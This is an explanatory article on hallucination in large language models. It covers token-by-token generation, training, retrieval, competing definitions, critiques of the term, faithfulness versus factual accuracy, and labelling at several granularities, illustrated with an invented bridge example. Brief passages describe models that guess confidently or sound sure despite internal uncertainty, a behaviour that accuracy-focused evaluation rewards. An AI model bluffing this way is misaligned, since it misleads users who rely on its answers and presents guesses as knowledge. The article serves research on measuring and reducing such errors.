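# Hallucination in large language models: definitions, causes and word-level annotation

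## Language models and a worked example of hallucination

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their output is fluent and often right, but some of it is false, and some has no basis in the document the user supplied. Researchers use the term hallucination for content in generated text that the chosen reference contradicts or, under stricter definitions, fails to support. The reference is whatever a reader checks the text against, which may be a supplied document, a short reference answer, or the facts of the world. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations only as plausible statements that are false, while Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, also counts claims that the supplied evidence does not support.

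### One token at a time

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. In English, a token averages roughly three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. Each model has its own fixed vocabulary of tokens, so the cuts fall in different places for different models. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual size of that vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

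Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of "I wrote a", after which a good model gives a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle". Usually no single token has most of the probability. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", and spread the remaining 78% over thousands of other tokens.

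The program running the model then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the longer text. The loop ends when the pick is a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

*p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

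Each factor depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written, including any mistakes. The loop itself does not check finished sentences against a record of the facts.

The program can always pick the most probable token, which gives the same answer every time and, as Barolo notes, tends towards dull and repetitive text. Most systems instead adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, then draw a token at random in proportion to the adjusted values. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In Barolo's example, "participants" is 1.33 times as likely as "women". At a temperature of 0.5 the ratio grows to 1.78, and at 2 it shrinks to 1.15. The lower the temperature, the more the draw favours the most probable tokens. Because the draw is random, the same question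 can get different answers.

Many current models also generate reasoning before the visible answer. The same loop produces these reasoning tokens, though users may never see them.

### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large collection of numbers that start out random. Pretraining gives them useful values. As McCoy and colleagues describe it, the training program shows the model many passages of text, and the model predicts what comes next at each position. The program then reveals the actual next word and adjusts the parameters so that the same word would get a higher probability next time. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, so reducing the error means giving real text a higher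 probability.

Nobody has to label the text for pretraining, because the "right answer" is only the token that came next in the document, so pretraining can use enormous collections. Barolo describes Dolma, an open collection from the Allen Institute for AI that contains three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. As OpenAI points out, no statement in the collection is labelled true or false.

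Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't necessarily do so helpfully. Given a question, it may well produce three more questions, as if continuing a web page of exam papers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes base models as not yet suited to most practical uses. They need further training to become models that answer questions.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls everything after the large-scale training on mainly web text post-training. Two steps are common. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers, which people may have written for the purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and training then adjusts the language model's parameters to favour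 answers that the second model scores highly. This process directly rewards preferred answers, which may also be true, but Türkoğlu warns engineers to test preference and truth separately.

Post-training once used far less computation than pretraining. According to Türkoğlu, pretraining GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. For InstructGPT, the version OpenAI later trained to follow instructions, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. Developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, especially for reasoning, so that ratio is not a reliable guide to current models. Even so, most of the facts a model has learned still come from pretraining.

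### Answering from memory and answering from a text

Ordinary use does not change a language model's parameters after training. If a user asks a question without supplying any source text and the system has no search tool, the answer must come from those parameters. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, call this store parametric memory, and researchers call answering from it closed-book, as in an exam without notes. The store has a cutoff date and gaps. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, none declined to answer and all three were wrong. One offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another an investment fund, and the third "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

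The alternative is to give the model a text to work from. The user may paste in a report and ask for a summary, or the system may search for suitable documents itself before the model starts to write. Lewis and colleagues introduced the second arrangement as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its content. Their system turned the question into a similar list, found the passages whose lists matched it best (typically five or ten), and joined each passage to the question before generating the answer. Every factor in the formula above then also depends on the retrieved passage *z*, so *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) becomes *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *z*, *y*₁). Present-day systems often simply place the passages in the prompt.

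On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the RAG system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best closed-book model scored 36.6%, even though it had 11 billion parameters and the part of the RAG system that wrote the answers had only 400 million. These systems are old, and their scores are low by today's standards. A second test showed that changing the edition of Wikipedia behind the system changed its answers without any retraining. Lewis and colleagues asked it to name world leaders. With the 2016 edition, Türkoğlu reports, it got 70% of the 2016 leaders right but only 4% of the 2018 ones.

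A model that is given a text can still draw on what it memorized in training. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, the RAG system still got 11.8% of the items right, presumably from its parameters. Lewis and colleagues also found that when their system wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, the retrieved document mattered for the first token and much less after that, because the parameters were enough to complete the title. The memorized title was correct, but a model can also add memorized details that are wrong or absent from the text it was supposed to use. According to Türkoğlu, on tasks that called for the supplied text alone, InstructGPT added information missing from that text in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

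Skill at answering from memory is also a poor guide to skill at answering from a given document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, scored models separately on hard questions answered from memory and on long answers that had to stay within a given document. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on the document test and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, but from memory o3 scored 57.1% and Claude 30.6%. Newer models have replaced both. The reversal between the two models is stronger evidence than the gap between Claude's own two scores, which could arise because the tests differ in difficulty and in how they score an answer.

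### The Harlan Bridge

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. The bridge, its designer and all the figures are invented. Suppose a user gives a model this source text and asks for a short description of the bridge:

> The Harlan Bridge opened in 1931. It was designed by Ruth Okafor and is 412 metres long.

The model produces this answer:

> The Harlan Bridge was designed by Ruth Okafor. It opened in 1937. It is 412 metres long and carries about 9,000 cars a day.

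The answer matches the source on the designer and the length, but it also contains two errors that read as smoothly as the correct parts. It gives the year as 1937, while the source has 1931. It also gives a traffic figure of 9,000 cars, which is a different kind of error because the source doesn't mention traffic.

Whether this answer is hallucinated depends on what it is checked against. The year contradicts the source. The source does not support the traffic figure either, but whether that counts as hallucination depends on how strict the definition is. Either claim could still be true of the world. A road authority might really have counted 9,000 cars a day, even though the model did not get that figure from the source. The source might also have the date wrong, in which case 1937 could be the correct year even though the answer was supposed to follow the source. If the user had supplied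 no source, the answer could be checked only against the facts of the world.

Even with the reference settled, saying that an answer contains a hallucination does not show where the error is. Most of the 24 words in the bridge answer are fine. Kalai and colleagues mention the related difficulty of defining and measuring hallucination in responses with several vague claims. They avoid it for their mathematical purposes by counting a whole text as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. Under that rule, the whole bridge answer is an error because one year is wrong.

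### Labels and their sizes

An annotator, who may be a person or a program, compares a piece of text with the reference and gives it a label, such as "supported" or "hallucinated". Researchers use collections of these labels to test models and to train detectors, which are programs that predict which parts of an output are hallucinated. They have labeled text in pieces of at least four sizes.

A response-level label is a single verdict on a whole answer. Cheng and colleagues use such labels in their image-based tests, where an automated judge decides, among other things, whether an answer contains any contradiction. One answer about a painted mural covered all the essential facts but failed the contradiction check because it said the artist's signature was in white on the mural, when the name was in black below it.

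Sentence-level annotation labels each sentence of an answer separately. *ANAH* (2024), a bilingual dataset, contains about 12,000 of these annotations for about 4,300 answers. Each annotation includes a passage retrieved as the reference, the type of hallucination if there is one, and a correction.

A claim is one statement that can be true or false on its own, and a sentence may contain several. The last sentence about the bridge contains two, one about length and one about traffic. FEVER, a fact-checking dataset on which Lewis and colleagues tested their system, gives each claim one of three verdicts: supported by Wikipedia, refuted by Wikipedia, or not enough information to decide.

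Word-level labels are the smallest of the four and mark whether each word belongs to a hallucination. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) assembled 828,962 labelled words from 91,869 model answers to questions about images. The answers average about nine words. Annotators can also mark a span, an unbroken stretch of text, and a program can then mark each word inside it.

Here is the bridge answer at all four sizes, with the source as the reference and unsupported content counted as a fault:

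| Size | Number of labels | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | Hallucinated |
| Sentence | 3 | First sentence supported; second and third hallucinated |
| Claim | 4 | Designer and length supported; opening year contradicted; traffic unsupported |
| Word | 24 | "1937" and "carries about 9,000 cars a day" hallucinated (7 words); the other 17 not |

The bottom row involves a choice about which words to mark. Another annotator could mark "in 1937" or all of "It opened in 1937", and one who assumes that a bridge carries cars might mark only "about 9,000".

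## What counts as a hallucination

Annotators need a definition of hallucination before they can decide which words of the bridge answer to mark, but researchers have not agreed on one. The word's meaning has changed several times since researchers borrowed it from psychiatry, and some of the older meanings are still in use.

### How the meaning widened

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an outside stimulus. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word's first technical use to computer vision, where it had a positive sense. Programs were designed to hallucinate, which meant inventing plausible detail to sharpen a blurred photograph or fill a missing patch.

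By 2018 researchers were also using the word for a fault. That year, Rohrbach and colleagues used it for image captions that mention objects absent from the picture, and Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, placed such outputs at the extreme end of translation failures and described two kinds, "detached" and "oscillatory", the second of which gets stuck repeating itself. In this narrow sense, a translation that followed its source but got one year wrong was a bad translation rather than a hallucination, and the bridge answer would not be a hallucination either.

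Researchers studying summarization began to use "hallucination" for smaller errors. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues counted any part of a summary that the input document did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. Once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, many researchers stopped requiring a source for comparison and used the word for fluent statements that are factually wrong.

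Some recent definitions are wider still. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes logical inconsistencies and failures to follow the user's instructions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) adds "ethical violations" such as defamation.

A wide definition can make a result sound stronger than it is. Cossio describes a proof that hallucination is inevitable for every computable language model. The proof defines a hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and a function that gives the one correct output for each input. Under this definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be the correct output. The proof therefore shows that for any such model there are some questions it cannot always answer correctly, but not that the model must state falsehoods, since it could decline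 to answer.

### Two definitions that disagree

Ji and colleagues define hallucinated text as "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", while Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods". Some text counts as a hallucination under one definition but not the other.

If the traffic figure in the bridge answer happens to be true, it isn't a falsehood, but it is still unfaithful to the source. The same goes for the year if the source has the date wrong. The definitions also differ on whether an error must sound plausible or confident. Ji and colleagues count gibberish as a hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues require the error to be plausible. A wrong guess that begins "I'm not sure, but" isn't confident, but it is still unfaithful to the source.

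Neither group treats its definition as final. Ji and colleagues accept that unsupported additions can be correct and even useful, and note that researchers tolerate them more in open-ended conversation than in summaries. Kalai and colleagues "side-step these definitional tangles" and work with an abstract set of errors.

### The unified definition

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring such disagreements into the open. They define hallucination as inaccurate modelling of a world, where the inaccuracy shows in the output. Anyone who measures it has to specify four things:

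- The **reference world model**, *W*, fixes what is true for the task. It may be a document, a database, a simulator or the facts of the real world. Formally it consists of the possible states of that world, the possible histories of the interaction (instructions, dialogue, logs), and rules about which combinations of the two are allowed.
- The **view function**, *V*, picks out the part of *W* that is available to the model for a given input *x*. When a model answers from memory, *V* is empty, but *W* still exists and the answer can still be false.
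- The **conflict policy**, *P*, settles which source wins when sources disagree.
- The **truth function**, *T*, takes a single claim *c* and returns true, false or unknown, given *W*, *P* and *x*.

The evaluator then splits the output into claims. The output contains a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim. Liu and colleagues let whoever designs the evaluation decide how to split the output.

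An ordinary answer key is a special case in which *W* never changes. The extra parts matter most for agents, which act over several steps. In a game, an agent may be able to see an object only if it picked up a lamp ten moves earlier, and a fixed key can't capture that.

Liu and colleagues open with an example in which a prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. They expect a summarization researcher to call this answer a hallucination and a general question-answering researcher to disagree.

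The four parts explain why. If *W* is the passage and the policy is that nothing overrides it, the claim that Holmes has no address is false, so the answer contains a hallucination. The claim that he is fictional is unknown, because the passage doesn't cover it. If *W* is the real world, both claims are true. The prompt is the same in both cases, so the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of reference and of what may override it.

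For the bridge, suppose that a city archive gives the opening year as 1937, records 9,000 cars a day, and agrees with the source text about the designer and the length. The verdict now depends on which reference the evaluator chooses and which one wins a conflict:

| Reference and policy | "Opened in 1937" | "About 9,000 cars a day" | Does the answer hallucinate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text only | False | Unknown | Yes |
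| Archive only | True | True | No |
| Both, source text wins conflicts | False | True | Yes |
| Both, archive wins conflicts | True | True | No |

In the third row the traffic figure is true because the archive fills a gap in the source text without contradicting it.

### Claims with an unknown truth value

If the source text is the only reference, the bridge answer counts as a hallucination only because of the year. Without the sentence about 1937, no claim would be false, so there would be no hallucination under the unified definition, even though the source gives no basis for the traffic figure. Liu and colleagues state that evaluators should label such claims "unknown" and not automatically treat them as hallucinations.

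Many annotation schemes would mark the traffic figure anyway. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still defines hallucination as unfaithful information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable". Extrinsic hallucination, which is content that a source neither supports nor contradicts, has been a standard category for years. This is a problem for a definition meant to cover all the earlier ones.

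An evaluator can avoid this problem by adding a rule to *W*. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user tells a web agent to press "Submit" on a payment form that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, and the agent tries to click a Submit button anyway. The example includes a rule that the page's code lists every element on the page, so the claim that a Submit button exists is false rather than unknown. A similar rule for the bridge would make any detail missing from the source false, and the traffic figure would then be a hallucination. The strict and lenient schemes would differ only by this rule, which the evaluator would have to state.

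Rules like this are easiest to state in small artificial worlds. Liu and colleagues use the example of chess, where a program can check a statement such as "White can capture Black's queen in one move" against the board without a human annotator. No complete reference exists for open questions about the real world, so they recommend using a limited, dated one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and accept that the result measures consistency with that snapshot rather than absolute truth.

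### HalluLens and the training data as reference

When a model answers from memory, it has no source document to be faithful to. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the training data instead. They redefine extrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with that data, and they treat factual accuracy as a separate problem with its own tests.

Some researchers separate hallucination from factual error partly for practical reasons. Judging factual accuracy requires an outside authority, which can be hard to define and open to dispute. The remedies also differ. Declining to answer when uncertain makes a model hallucinate less but does not add to its knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply facts it never learned.

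The difficulty is that evaluators usually can't search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models trained on it. Their benchmark has three new tasks:

- **Short questions.** A program writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages for each test, so that models are unlikely to have seen them before. One example asks who played flute on "Living in the Material World".
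- **Long answers.** The models respond to 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph. Another model splits each response into claims, and the system checks them against Wikipedia only. A search of the whole web could turn up facts from after the model's training.
- **Things that don't exist.** The prompts ask about invented names, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica" or a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. The model should decline, because its training data can't contain anything about them.

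On the short questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o declined to answer 4% of the time, and 45% of the answers it gave were wrong. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% of the time, and 27% of its answers were wrong. GPT-4o therefore answered about 43% of all questions incorrectly, and Llama about 12%. But GPT-4o also answered more questions correctly, 53% against 32%. Both models date from 2024, and their successors would score differently.

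Using Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data blurs the benchmark's distinction between hallucination and factual error. A wrong answer that a model learned from a careless web page is not a hallucination by Bang and colleagues' definition, since part of the training data supports it, but their test counts it as one because the test compares answers only with Wikipedia. On the short questions, the benchmark therefore measures disagreement with Wikipedia, which is close to the factual accuracy they wanted to treat separately. The task with invented names fits the definition much better.

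### Borderline cases

**Outdated facts.** Bang and colleagues imagine a user asking about the latest Summer Olympics. The model's training data ends in September 2023, so it names the Tokyo Games of 2021, although Paris has since hosted the 2024 Games. They call this a factual error, not a hallucination, but it fits Kalai and colleagues' phrase because the answer is confident, plausible and false. Under the unified definition, whether the answer is a hallucination depends on the date of the reference. Tokyo is correct against a snapshot from 2023 but wrong against one from 2025. The distinction helps developers, who can fix the answer with newer data or a search tool, but it doesn't help a user who relies on the answer.

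Researchers disagree about whether a false statement copied from training data is a hallucination. If a web page in the training data wrongly gave a bridge's opening year as 1937, a model that repeated it from memory would be wrong but not hallucinating, on Bang and colleagues' view. Kalai and colleagues list falsehoods in training data among the causes of hallucination. Ji and colleagues count even some true statements as hallucinations, such as a real person's email address recited from training data, because the address is not in the source the model was given. An annotator who sees only the answer and a reference can't tell a copied error from an invented one, so word-level labels can't record the difference.

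**Reasoning errors.** If the model writes that the bridge opened in 1931 and so turned 80 in 2001, it has made an arithmetic error. Kalai and colleagues call a similar error, miscounting the letters in a word, a hallucination. The unified definition also covers the bridge error if the rules of *W* include arithmetic. Li and colleagues also include "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is true but the model reached it through faulty reasoning or without support in its training data. This may be a real weakness, but an annotator would find no false words to mark.

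A truth function that takes claims one at a time can miss contradictions. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter gives a medical example in his blog post *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025). A summary of a consultation contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer". One of these must be false, but a reader without the consultation record can't tell which, so the function would return unknown for both.

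Liu and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for mistakes about the state of the world. They exclude planning errors, such as when an agent reads a page correctly but presses the wrong button. They also exclude cases where a model has some internal sign of uncertainty but has learned to sound sure regardless. This second exclusion is hard to maintain because their formal test is based only on the claims in the output. If a model answers "1937" and is wrong, the answer counts as a hallucination even if the model was bluffing. Kalai and colleagues treat this kind of confident guessing as the central case of hallucination.

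**Hedged statements.** Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would count only confident errors as hallucinations, because a hedge warns the reader to check. The unified definition does not cover "the bridge probably opened in 1937", though it can treat "there is a 70% chance that it opened in 1937" as a claim about probability. Kim and colleagues audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

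When a user asks for fiction, such as a ghost story set on the Harlan Bridge, the model is supposed to make things up. Bang and colleagues set such uses aside in a footnote. Under the unified definition, the story can serve as the reference world, in which case the ghost is fine but an unexplained change in its name would be an error.

### Critics of the definitions and of the word

In "The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination" (2024), Kees van Deemter examined how researchers classify errors in systems that turn data into text, and proposed a synthesis based on logic. He covered both omissions and hallucinations. In practice, that would mean checking what an answer leaves out as well as what it adds, because a search for false claims does not detect omissions.

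Reiter objects to yes-or-no labels. If a summary wrongly reports that a patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong treatment, whereas the same mistake about the patient's wife probably does little harm. He would therefore prefer a system with more hallucinations overall if fewer of them were serious. He would also count true statements that mislead as hallucinations. His example is a basketball report that reads "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Severity ratings would be easy to add to existing labels, but counting misleading truths is a bigger change because annotators would have to predict what readers will infer, and they would probably disagree more often.

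Venkit and colleagues audited the research literature in 2024 and found, according to Kim and colleagues, that the share of papers that define hallucination had fallen steadily since 2021. They also asked researchers about the term, and about 40% preferred "fabrication". "Fabrication" suits the traffic figure, which has no basis in the source, better than the opening year, which may be a garbled version of a real date.

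Others prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that people produce to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. The switch would direct attention to missing knowledge and away from perception. Kim and colleagues accept the term for only some of the errors. They ask a model the same question in different words, with different instructions and sampling settings, and sort the questions it originally got wrong:

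- If any version gets the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". They take this name from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know it was Noah.
- If every version gets a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation.
- If no version gets the right answer and at least one gets a hedge or an "I don't know", they record expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination.

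This sorting can help developers choose a remedy. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 existing methods on two models, the methods for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. A developer could therefore try rewording the prompt before paying for new data or retraining. About ten rewordings were enough for fairly stable labels. But each label describes a question rather than an individual answer, so it doesn't show whether a particular answer is a hallucination. For example, a user might get a confident "1937", but the question would still fall under uncertainty if one rewording produced "I don't know" and none produced the right year.

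In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed calling model output "bullshit" instead, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a way to measure how reliable users find language models, summarizes the objection that "hallucination" wrongly suggests the model has misperceived something. The new word would discourage people from treating errors as rare lapses in a system that otherwise aims at the truth. It is less useful for annotation because it describes how a model produces all its text, whether correct or not. An annotator still needs a word that distinguishes the wrong year from the correct length of the bridge.

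Those who keep "hallucination" mostly defend it as convenient, without claiming it is accurate. Ji and colleagues justify the comparison by arguing that hallucinated text looks as real to the reader as the rest, much as a hallucination feels like a real perception. Liu and colleagues think the word is too well established to ban or replace, and would rather researchers stated what they mean by it. Kim and colleagues keep it as the general term because "confabulation", in its clinical sense, covers only one of the two kinds of error they found.

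## Faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy

Much of the disagreement over whether an answer contains a hallucination comes from using two different tests. One is faithfulness, which is agreement with the source or instructions the model received, and the other is factuality, which is agreement with real-world facts, regardless of the source.

An annotator can check faithfulness with only the source and the answer, but checking factuality requires outside evidence, which can change. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes an answer that gives the number of EU countries using the euro as 19. The annotation marks this as an error and gives 20 as the correct number, but Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, so the correct number is now 21. A faithfulness label doesn't go out of date unless the source or the answer changes.

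### The four combinations

Neither verdict settles the other. Suppose that the Harlan Bridge really opened in 1931, that Ruth Okafor really designed it, and that the road authority really counts about 9,000 cars a day. Suppose also that the bridge is 421 metres long, and that "412" in the source text is a misprint. The four claims in the model's answer then land in four different places:

| | True | False |
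|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | "designed by Ruth Okafor" | "412 metres long" |
| **The source does not support it** | "about 9,000 cars a day" | "opened in 1937" |

The model copied the length faithfully from the source, but the length is wrong. The traffic figure is right, although the model didn't take it from the source and produced it either from training data or by chance. Most sources are right about most things, so checks for faithfulness and factual accuracy often give the same result, and it is easy to substitute one for the other.

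Inconsistent terms have added to the confusion. Ji and colleagues noticed that papers on summarization used "faithfulness", "factual errors" and "factual consistency" for the same phenomenon. Recent papers often separate the two tests but treat failing each one as a different type of hallucination. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), an Arabic question-answering benchmark, describes factual hallucinations as output that contradicts verifiable knowledge, and faithfulness hallucinations as output that lacks support in the input "even if it is factually correct". An annotator who has to choose one type per error will have trouble with "1937", which fails both tests.

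### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

A claim that contradicts the source, such as "1937" in the bridge answer, is an intrinsic hallucination. The traffic figure is extrinsic because the source neither supports nor contradicts it.

Both terms describe how a claim relates to the source, so an extrinsic hallucination is not necessarily false, and even an intrinsic one can be true. If the model had written "421 metres", its claim would have been correct even though it contradicted the misprinted source.

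Papers that adopt the training-data definition from Bang and colleagues classify some errors differently. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), for example, tests for intrinsic hallucination with questions that the supplied passage can't answer. If a model invents an answer, the passage may well neither support nor contradict it, which would make the answer extrinsic under the older definition.

### Unsupported spans in news summaries

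The two terms go back to Maynez, Narayan and colleagues' *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They randomly sampled 500 articles from the test set of XSum, a collection of BBC articles that each come with a one-sentence summary by the journalist. They paired each article with that summary and with summaries from four automatic systems, which gave 2,500 pairs. For every pair, three trained annotators marked each span that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic.

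The original definitions differed slightly from the ones above. A hallucination was intrinsic if the system misused material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material from elsewhere. One article was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. A system called his rival "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office, although it doesn't confirm that he had held it. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith". They class "Nigel" as extrinsic because the name isn't in the article, even though it conflicts with "Zac". By the same reasoning, "1937" would probably be extrinsic, so the counts from 2020 can't be compared directly with counts under the newer definitions.

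The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word in common. The last column gives the percentage that were unfaithful but true.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
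| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | Not checked |

The sentences journalists wrote to introduce their articles failed the faithfulness test about as often as the machines' sentences did. These introductions often contained true details that the rest of the article did not repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the introductions were factual and left them out of the second round.

In that round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether each of 1,869 machine summaries with marked hallucinations was true. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The figure is about 94% for the four systems combined, but just under 90% for BertS2S alone.

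These percentages probably overstate how much of the added content was false, because each verdict covered a whole summary. Maynez and colleagues give an example from a fifth system, which was not in the human study. Its summary correctly dated the election to 2016, which the article had not mentioned, but renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin". The summary is false as a whole, even though one of its additions is true. Annotators in the human study marked which words lacked support, but did not record which of those words were true.

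In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) examined individual entities, such as names. They reached the more favourable conclusion that much of the hallucinated content was factual and could give readers useful background. Examining smaller units may explain part of the difference, but the two groups may also have studied different systems.

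Maynez and colleagues also assumed the articles were correct. They counted every faithful summary as factual, and their annotators had to reject any summary that contradicted its article. Under those rules, the misprinted "412 metres" would count as true. The assumption is reasonable for BBC news but less so for a web page that a search tool retrieves.

### Two formulas for one label

A summary has a full article as its source, but many tests of hallucination detectors use questions with short reference answers. A model answers each question, and a program labels the answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with the reference. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, show that this label can reflect either faithfulness to a source or factual accuracy.

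In their notation, *a* is an answer, *R* is the set of reference answers and *c* is a claim in *a*. *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, *R* ⊭ *c* means that it doesn't, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that it contradicts the claim. A label of 1 means "hallucinated" and 0 means "not hallucinated":

- **Faithfulness label** = 1 if *R* ⊭ *c* for at least one claim *c* in *a*.
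- **Factual-correctness label** = 1 if, for at least one claim *c* in *a*, either *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or *c* is verifiable and not true.

"Verifiable" here refers to specific details, such as names, dates or numbers. An answer like "I am not sure" gets a 0 for factual correctness because it makes no specific false claim.

Suppose the question is when the Harlan Bridge opened, and the reference answer is just "1931":

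| Answer | Faithfulness label | Factual-correctness label |
|---|---|---|
| "1931" | 0 | 0 |
| "1937" | 1 | 1 |
| "1931, and it is 900 metres long" | 1 | 1 |
| "1931, to a design by Ruth Okafor" | 1 | 0 |

The labels differ only for the last answer, which adds a true detail that isn't in the reference. Chatbots often add such details.

The factual-correctness formula fails any claim that contradicts the reference, even if the claim is true. If the reference misprints the bridge's length as "412 metres", the correct answer, "421 metres", gets a 1. Read literally, the formula also gives "412 metres" a 1, because that figure is false. In practice the misprint would pass, because Valjakka and colleagues' annotators checked the reference first and looked elsewhere only if it did not settle the claim.

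### Agreement beyond chance

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three collections: TriviaQA (factual trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One person labelled all 900 for factual correctness, and a second person independently labelled 300 of them. They agreed on 271 of those 300 (90.3%).

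Two people who assigned labels at random would also agree some of the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each labelled items at random but kept their own proportion of "hallucinated" labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. They reached 0.808, which Valjakka and colleagues call strong.

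They then had seven AI models judge the same 900 answers and compared each model's labels with the first annotator's. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged Llama-3-8B's 300 answers with a faithfulness prompt. The annotator had labelled 134 of these answers as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 flagged 133 of those 134, plus 110 that the annotator had passed, for a total of 243. The two agreed on 189 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.63. By chance, both would label 0.447 × 0.81 of the answers as hallucinated and 0.553 × 0.19 as not hallucinated, so *p*ₑ is about 0.467. Kappa is therefore (0.63 − 0.467) / (1 − 0.467), or about 0.306.

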